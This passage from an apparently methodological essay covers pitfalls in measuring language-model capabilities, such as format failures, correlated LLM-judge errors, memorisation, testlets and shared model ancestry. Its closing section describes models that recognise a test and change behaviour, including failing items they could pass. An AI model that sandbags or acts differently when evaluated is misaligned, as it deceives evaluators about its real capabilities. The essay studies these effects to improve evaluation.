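A flat line at zero is less informative than a flat line at 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. On a task with no options to guess from, a model's chance of success could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without producing a pass in 100 attempts. A plot of the right token's probability can hide the same growth, because a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1% still leaves the probability very small. The evaluator should also plot the logarithm of the probability. A steady climb in the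 logarithm before the pass rate jumps would mean that the model was already improving.

#### What happens between checkpoints

The Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and each step uses about two million tokens. A jump from one checkpoint to the next could therefore have been a gradual rise over up to two billion tokens. If the rise from 10% to 90% took 500 steps, there would be an even chance that no checkpoint fell within it, in which case the curve would appear to jump instantly.

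A rise over 1,000 steps is still abrupt relative to the full 143,000, but less so for skills that a model learns early. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the model doubles the amount of text it has seen, so a rise between those two checkpoints could be quite slow compared with all the training before it. Baherwani and colleagues tested some new 160-million-parameter models every ten steps to compare different kinds of early training. Tests that frequent could also show the shape of the rise.

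Even a perfect record would probably not show learning in one step in Bower's sense. Each training step usually changes the network's weights only slightly, so its success probabilities should normally pass through intermediate values. It is more useful to ask how long a model stays at those values. If it stays there for 50 steps out of 143,000, an evaluator who tests a finished model will almost never find the capability partly learned, and treating it as present or absent would do little harm.

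### From small models to large ones

All of these networks are much smaller than current frontier models. Zhao and colleagues studied addition and counting with networks that fit on a single graphics processor, and MMLU with Qwen models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues note that their Pythia models all had under a billion parameters and that the tasks were elementary, and they leave open whether the findings apply to more sophisticated capabilities.

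The results also suggest that the clusters are most visible when a model is barely large enough for a task or has barely enough relevant data. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the smaller Qwen model split into two clusters, while runs of the larger one consistently scored at least about 25%. All ten runs of the larger Pythia model learned to copy, although that would still be fairly likely if each run had a one-in-ten chance of failing. Frontier models are far larger, and have far more data, than they need to learn to copy or to answer in a given format. If the pattern continues, luck in training should matter most for tasks that frontier models can only just learn.

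That would affect how we interpret jumps like the one on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each came from one long and expensive training run, and repeating Sol's with different seeds might have produced a model that could break in. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and OpenAI probably hasn't trained Sol many times. The two models presumably also differ in much more than their seeds, so the results on small networks show only that luck may be part of the explanation.

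It is also unclear whether a complicated capability would arrive as suddenly as copying. Breaking into a network, for example, takes many smaller skills. If an attack needs all of them, the success rate could jump when the agent acquires the last one. But if the agent can work around missing skills, the rate could rise gradually, even if it acquires each skill abruptly. The Pythia results are compatible with both possibilities, because each test required only one token of output.

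Developers could learn more without training a frontier model hundreds of times. They already save checkpoints during training, and could closely test the ones around any sharp gain on a dangerous task. Researchers without access to those checkpoints could apply Zhao and colleagues' method to larger open-weight models, replacing the last layers many times and retraining on harder tasks. They would have to score the answer format separately from the task itself, so that they don't mistake a cluster of models that can't answer in the right format for one that lacks the capability.

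## How model outputs break the assumptions of these methods

The small Qwen models that scored near zero on MMLU failed because they couldn't answer in the right format, which had little to do with their academic knowledge. Statistical models of test results allow for such failures but usually assume they are random, so that a slip on one item doesn't help predict a slip on the next. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that this assumption is reasonable for people but not for AI models, whose errors depend systematically on wording, settings and context. Systematic errors can make a graded capability look all-or-none, and random errors can make an all-or-none capability look graded.

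### Format failures at random and on fixed items

Suppose a model can solve all 100 items on a test, but 30% of its outputs don't match the format the grader expects. If the failures are random, the model has a 70% chance of passing each item. Two runs will agree on about 58 items, and an analyst will correctly conclude that the slip rate is 0.3 and no capabilities are missing. Now suppose the format fails on the same 30 items every time, perhaps because their answers contain a comma. The score is still 70, but the model passes the same 70 items on every attempt and never passes the other 30. The analyst will classify those 30 items as impossible for the model, even though it can solve them.

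The same failures can also distort ρ, the correlation between two attempts at the same item. ρ is 1 if success is purely all-or-none and 0 if the model has the same chance on every item. In this table, the format fails 30% of the time and the model would otherwise score 60%. The observed score is 42% in all four cases.

| True capability | True ρ | ρ if format fails at random | ρ if format fails on fixed items |
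|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 60 items, never the other 40 | 1 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Solves every item 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Random failures make the all-or-none model look partly graded, and fixed failures have the opposite effect on the graded model. More attempts in the same format would make the estimate of ρ more precise but would not correct it.

The simplest fix is to record each output as pass, fail or unscorable. If format failures are random, dividing the pass rate by the share of scorable outputs recovers the model's success probability. If the model never produces a scorable output for an item, the evaluator should treat the result as missing and ask for the answer in a different format.

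A more tolerant grader also helps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on logic problems with a proof checker that overlooks small deviations in notation and reports the first real error. Leading models often planned a proof well but made mistakes carrying it out. Many models also rejected steps from their own proofs when shown those steps in isolation. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the rule it broke.

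#### Cut-off outputs and refusals

Failures caused by an output limit are not random, because harder items usually need longer answers. Suppose a model would solve half of the hardest items without an output limit, but its reasoning on them always runs past the limit. It will score zero on those items and keep its usual score on the rest, which looks like a sharp boundary in ability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept their problems and proofs short for this reason. An evaluator can also count the outputs that end exactly at the limit and rerun those items with a higher limit.

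Models differ in how often they refuse to answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, then had all the models answer them. For some questions, the model writing them first wrote a paragraph about the concept and based the question on it. Claude 3 Opus answered 87% of these but only 44% of the others. Some other models rarely refused either kind. Declining is the best response to such a question, but a pass-fail grader would count it as a failure. On ordinary questions, a cautious model could repeatedly score zero on topics it knows well. Leaving refusals out of the score could also mislead, because the questions a model chooses to answer may be the easier ones. It is better to report the refusal rate separately and to ask again with an instruction to give a best guess.

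### Graders that make the same mistakes

Cacioli's automated grader missed far more of one model's correct answers than another's. A language model used as a grader can also favour models that share its mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model as a judge by treating its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

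Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 items. A perfect model will score 80, and the other 20 items will look impossible for it. A weaker model solves 50 items, all among the 80 the judge gets right. On the judge's 20 errors, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge 60% of the time, so it gets 12 undeserved passes and scores 62. The measured gap is 18 points instead of the true 50, and the weaker model outscores the perfect one on the judge's 20 errors. An analyst could mistake those 20 items for a test of a separate skill that the stronger model lacks. Having people grade a sample of each model's answers, including ones the judge rejected, would help check for this.

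### Faulty and memorised items

A wrong answer key has a similar effect, and is one reason why BSDProbe found items that stronger models failed more often.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, look for such items without using an item response curve. If one ability governs the whole test, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. For each pair of items, they find the rule that best predicts results on item *j* from results on item *i*, provided that a better result on *i* never lowers the prediction for *j*. They then average over all the other items:

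$$\text{Fit}(i)=\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}R^2_{i\to j}$$

Here *p* is the number of items, *R*² is the share of variation the rule explains, and *s* is +1 if the two items tend to go together and −1 if they tend to go in opposite directions. A low value makes item *i* suspect.

On three AI benchmarks where reviewers had already identified bad items, this measure ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one 86% to 91% of the time. Ordinary correlations did almost as well, at 87% to 89%, so an evaluator can start with those. Neither method identifies what is wrong with an item, and both can flag a sound item that tests a different skill from the rest. Deleting every flagged item without reading it would therefore remove evidence that the test measures more than one ability.

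Memorised items cause the opposite error, because a model can pass them every time without the skill they are meant to test, and so appear to have mastered it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each new problem but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. If it attempts every item five times, it will pass 22.5% of them on all five attempts, compared with 3% if it had memorised none.

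Unusual certainty can be a sign that a model has memorized the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found bands of predictions at exactly 0 and 1, which is consistent with some of the outcomes having been in the training data. But a model may also be certain because it knows the subject. A better check is to change the numbers or names so that the right answer changes, or to write new items after the model's training cutoff. If success drops from nearly 100% to 50% on the altered versions, the original result mostly reflected memorization.

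### Items that share a passage

Language models avoid one common cause of dependence between items. A person may get tired during a test or learn from an earlier question, but a model that gets each item in a fresh context remembers nothing from the previous one. Separate calls to models also appear to be independent. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) queried eight language-model classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts and tested whether their answers to the same prompt were related. Only one prompt showed significant dependence at the 5% level, as expected by chance. (Eight yes-no answers have 256 possible combinations, so 100 calls could miss a weak relationship.)

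Shared content still links items. Psychologists call a group of questions about the same passage or figure a testlet. According to the summary in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, analysts who ignore testlets overestimate how precisely a test measures ability and get biased estimates of each item's difficulty and steepness.

Steepness matters most for all-or-none claims. In the simulations of *An Extension of Testlet-Based Equating to the Polytomous Testlet Response Theory Model*, the estimated steepness of pass-fail items was too high in every condition. *A modified expectation–maximization algorithm for accelerated item response theory model estimation* also found that testlets distorted steepness much more than they distorted the parameter related to difficulty. This can happen because the estimated ability partly measures how well each model understood the shared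 passage, so success on the questions about that passage rises sharply with estimated ability.

Latent class models have a related problem. In *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis*, Lee, Jung and Park (2020) warn that unmodelled dependence between items can produce classes that don't exist, usually because the analyst chooses too many. For example, AI models that misread one passage may appear as a class without the skill. If there are really two groups, the analyst may find three or four, which could make an all-or-none skill look graded.

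To detect the problem, analysts usually compare what is left over after fitting the curve. Yen's *Q*₃ is the correlation, across models, between the errors in predicting two items:

$$Q_{3,jk}=\text{corr}\big(x_j-P_j(\hat\theta),\;x_k-P_k(\hat\theta)\big)$$

The two errors should be nearly unrelated if ability explains everything the items share. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a related statistic, the modification index, which tests whether linking two items would improve the fit.

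The measured violations are mostly small. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports *Q*₃ for thousands of models on five benchmarks. After an adjustment, the share of item pairs above 0.20 ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K to 2.1% on TruthfulQA. This is good evidence against widespread dependence between items on these benchmarks, but most of their questions stand alone, so the results may not apply to tests with shared passages. Even a small share of pairs can affect many items. On the science benchmark ARC, 1.1% of pairs exceeded 0.20. If that rate held across all 839 items, the average item would be linked to about nine others.

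Dependence between items is hard to detect with few test-takers. In simulations with two classes of test-takers and ten pass-fail items, Lee, Jung and Park needed at least 500 test-takers to reliably detect a correlation of 0.5 between two items. They couldn't reliably detect a correlation of 0.2 even with 1,000. An evaluator with 30 models should therefore not rely on a test for dependence. It is safer to add up the results for each passage and treat the total as one item with several grades, or to use only one question per passage. With more data, an analyst can fit a testlet model, which includes a separate strength or weakness for each AI model on each passage.

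### Guesses that favour one answer

Items can also depend on one another because they have the same correct answer. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one task, Web of Lies, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128.

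| Model | Passed when the answer was "Yes" | Passed when the answer was "No" |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 |

The first two models almost certainly gave the same answer to every puzzle, one "Yes" and the other "No", though the data don't include their answers. As a result, each appears to have completely mastered one kind of puzzle and to be unable to do the other. Two runs of either model would probably agree on every item, giving a ρ of 1 even though the model may have no relevant knowledge. An evaluator can detect constant answering by reversing each question so that the right answer changes, or by measuring sensitivity and criterion separately, as in signal detection theory.

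Luo and colleagues estimated how much such preferences affected each model's score. Their statistical model places AI models and items on a map, where success is more likely when the two are close together, and adds a term for the correct answer:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{pass})=\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert+\delta_{m,c(i)}$$

Here *θ* is the AI model's overall strength and *β* is how easy the item is. The distance between the model's position *z* and the item's position *w* captures other differences in which items suit which model, and *δ* is the model's advantage or disadvantage on items whose correct answer is *c*. Versions of Phi-3 and DeepSeek-R1 had total scores that differed by only 14 items, but one passed and the other failed on 2,158 items. Removing the *δ* term from their scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

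These new rankings aren't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions both by the probability of the option's letter and by the probability of its full text. Correcting the letter scores for answer preferences lowered the correlation between the two resulting rankings from 0.98 to 0.90. Changing how the question is asked is therefore probably better than correcting the scores afterwards.

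In another test, the letters changed while the options stayed in the same order. The models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. So a preference for particular letters can't explain most of their choices, but a preference for certain positions might, because the options never moved.

Models can also guess much better than chance. The questions about nonexistent concepts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had four options, so random guessing would have earned 25%. The models chose the question writer's "correct" answer 54% of the time. When the writer had first written a paragraph about the invented concept, agreement rose to 86%, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph. If we assume that models either know an answer or guess at random, these results imply that they knew 39% and 81% of the made-up facts.

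The longest option was often the right one in the second set, but this couldn't explain the whole result. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lower asymptote of an item response curve as a random guess rate, since it may also reflect preferences, memorised answers and learned shortcuts. On real items, good guessing can look like partial knowledge and make a capability seem more graded than it is. Evaluators can measure this guessing by showing the model the options without the question. Models can also do worse than chance if a wrong option is misleading enough, so evaluators should estimate the guess rate from data rather than from the number of options.

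### Models that are not independent test-takers

Psychologists can usually assume that one test-taker's answers are independent of another's, but many AI models start from the same base model or train on similar data. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

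More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of its three models, and excluding 154 questions that may have leaked hardly changed this.

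Some of this agreement would occur without shared ancestry, because tempting wrong options also attract independent test-takers. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a useful comparison, though those people were answering different questions. Item response models already account for some items being harder for everyone, so the problem is the similarity that remains after adjusting for ability and difficulty.

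Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models from ten families of ten, and results within a family still have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for correlated attempts then gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{100}{1+9\times0.5}\approx18$$

The 100 models provide about as much information about an item's pass rate as 18 independent models would. Model families can also form clusters that look like groups with and without a skill. An evaluator should check whether the clusters remain when the data include only one model per family, and should resample whole families when calculating uncertainty. Meng and colleagues found that newer models had an advantage on hard programming problems, but the advantage did not hold up under this check.

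Some results can be reliable even when models share ancestry. Li and colleagues calibrated items on some model families, tested them on others, and reported that the item parameters carried over reasonably well.

### Repeated attempts and changes of wording

Repeated attempts at a question can also be less informative than they seem. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always gives the same answer, so a lucky guess looks like a capability it always has. Raising the temperature restores some variation, but every attempt still uses the same wording of the question.

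Jo and Wilson describe what this leaves out. In their simplest version, the score on item *i* is

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+r(h)+g(c)+\varepsilon_i$$

where *θ* is the model's underlying score on the item and *ε* is random error. The other terms are systematic effects of the wording *x*, of settings *h* such as temperature, and of the context *c*. A benchmark normally has one wording per item, so *s* is the same on every attempt and the evaluator can't separate it from *θ*.

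Suppose there are ten natural ways to ask a question, and a model always passes with six of them and always fails with the other four. An evaluator who uses one wording will see the model pass every time or fail every time. An evaluator who picks a wording at random for each attempt will see it pass about 60% of the time. Both results are correct, but the first applies to one exact prompt and the second to the question as people might ask it. Evaluators should report variation between wordings separately from variation between attempts at one wording, because the 60% figure alone could suggest that success varies even when the prompt stays the same.

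Jo and Wilson recommend a clustered bootstrap for estimating a score across wordings. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeps all wordings of each item together, calculates the average score, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. This avoids treating ten wordings of one question as ten separate questions. Jo and Wilson applied the method to seven small open models on eight tasks that already had rewordings.

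The method assumes that the effects of wording average out to zero across all the ways people would naturally ask. Nobody knows the full range of those wordings, and rewordings from a single generator may share a style. Wordings from several people or from real users would be a better sample, though still imperfect.

### The same items in another language

Translation is a larger change of wording, and it alters the items' measured properties. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response curves to about 100 models' results on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven, with separate fits for each language. They then compared the ranking of items across languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). On the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19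 for the steepness of the curves.

Translating two items can change which one is steeper at a given ability, whereas stretching the ability scale can't. This is a problem for all-or-none claims, because a steep curve in English may reflect the wording more than the skill. Noisy estimates are unlikely to be the main explanation, since Dhar and colleagues found strong agreement within each language between estimates from separate halves of the models.

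Dhar and colleagues then tested whether each item became easier or harder than its English version, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. On average, the difficulty of 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items tested had changed significantly. The shares for the full benchmarks are somewhat lower, because they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty as a fixed reference and tested only the rest. Pooling several languages blends curves with different difficulties, which makes success look more gradual, as in the sorting example. Fitting each language separately avoids this.

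A model may also fail to show knowledge in one language that it can show in another. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested roughly 80 models in 13 languages. On questions unrelated to local culture, the models' ability was on average 0.79 units lower in the local language than in English, enough to reduce a 50% chance of success to 31%. On questions about local culture, the gap was usually smaller, and sometimes models did better in the local language. Zhang and colleagues infer that models often have better access to local knowledge in the local language, but that their weaker command of the language hides this advantage.

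The direction of translation could produce the same pattern. The general questions were translated from English, while the cultural ones were translated from local languages into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it would lower local-language scores on the first set and English scores on the second. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers reject poor translations, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Their method also assumes that a question is equally hard in every language, but the results of Dhar and colleagues contradict this for many questions. Still, failures in one language aren't enough to conclude that a model lacks a piece of knowledge.

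### Behaviour that changes during a test

All these methods also assume that a model behaves on the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than usual, or may fail items it could pass. If the wording of certain items reveals the test, the model's behaviour will change on every attempt at them, and the capability may look all-or-none. If the model recognises the test only sometimes, its results will look more graded. Evaluators can vary the features that make an item look like a test and compare the results with ordinary use, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test.

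| Assumption | How language models violate it | Direction of the error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring is stable | Format failures occur at random | Towards graded | Record unscorable outputs separately |
| Scoring is stable | Format failures, cut-offs or refusals recur on the same items | Towards all-or-none | Change the format, raise the output limit, ask for a best guess |
| The grader recognises correct answers | A model acting as judge rejects answers it would get wrong | Towards all-or-none, with false "impossible" items | Have people grade a sample from each model |
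| More ability never lowers success | The answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous | Towards all-or-none for strong models | Correlate items, then read the suspect ones |
| Passing an item shows the skill | The model has memorised the answer | Towards all-or-none | Alter the item or write a new one |
| Local independence | Items share a passage, template or source | Usually towards all-or-none, through steep curves and false classes | Check leftover correlations, combine linked items |
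| Guessing is uniform | The model prefers one answer or position | Towards all-or-none | Reverse the question, shuffle the options |
| Guessing is uniform | Option length and other cues reveal the answer | Often towards graded | Show the options without the question |
| Test-takers are independent | Models share ancestry and training data | Towards all-or-none, through false clusters | Use one model per family, resample families |
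| Attempts are independent | Low temperature repeats one answer | Towards all-or-none | Raise the temperature |
| Wording doesn't matter | Success depends on the phrasing | All-or-none with one wording, graded when pooled | Use several wordings and report each |
| Items keep their properties in translation | Difficulty and steepness change | Towards graded when pooled | Fit each language separately |
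| Behaviour is the same outside the test | The model recognises the test | Either | Vary the cues, compare with ordinary use |
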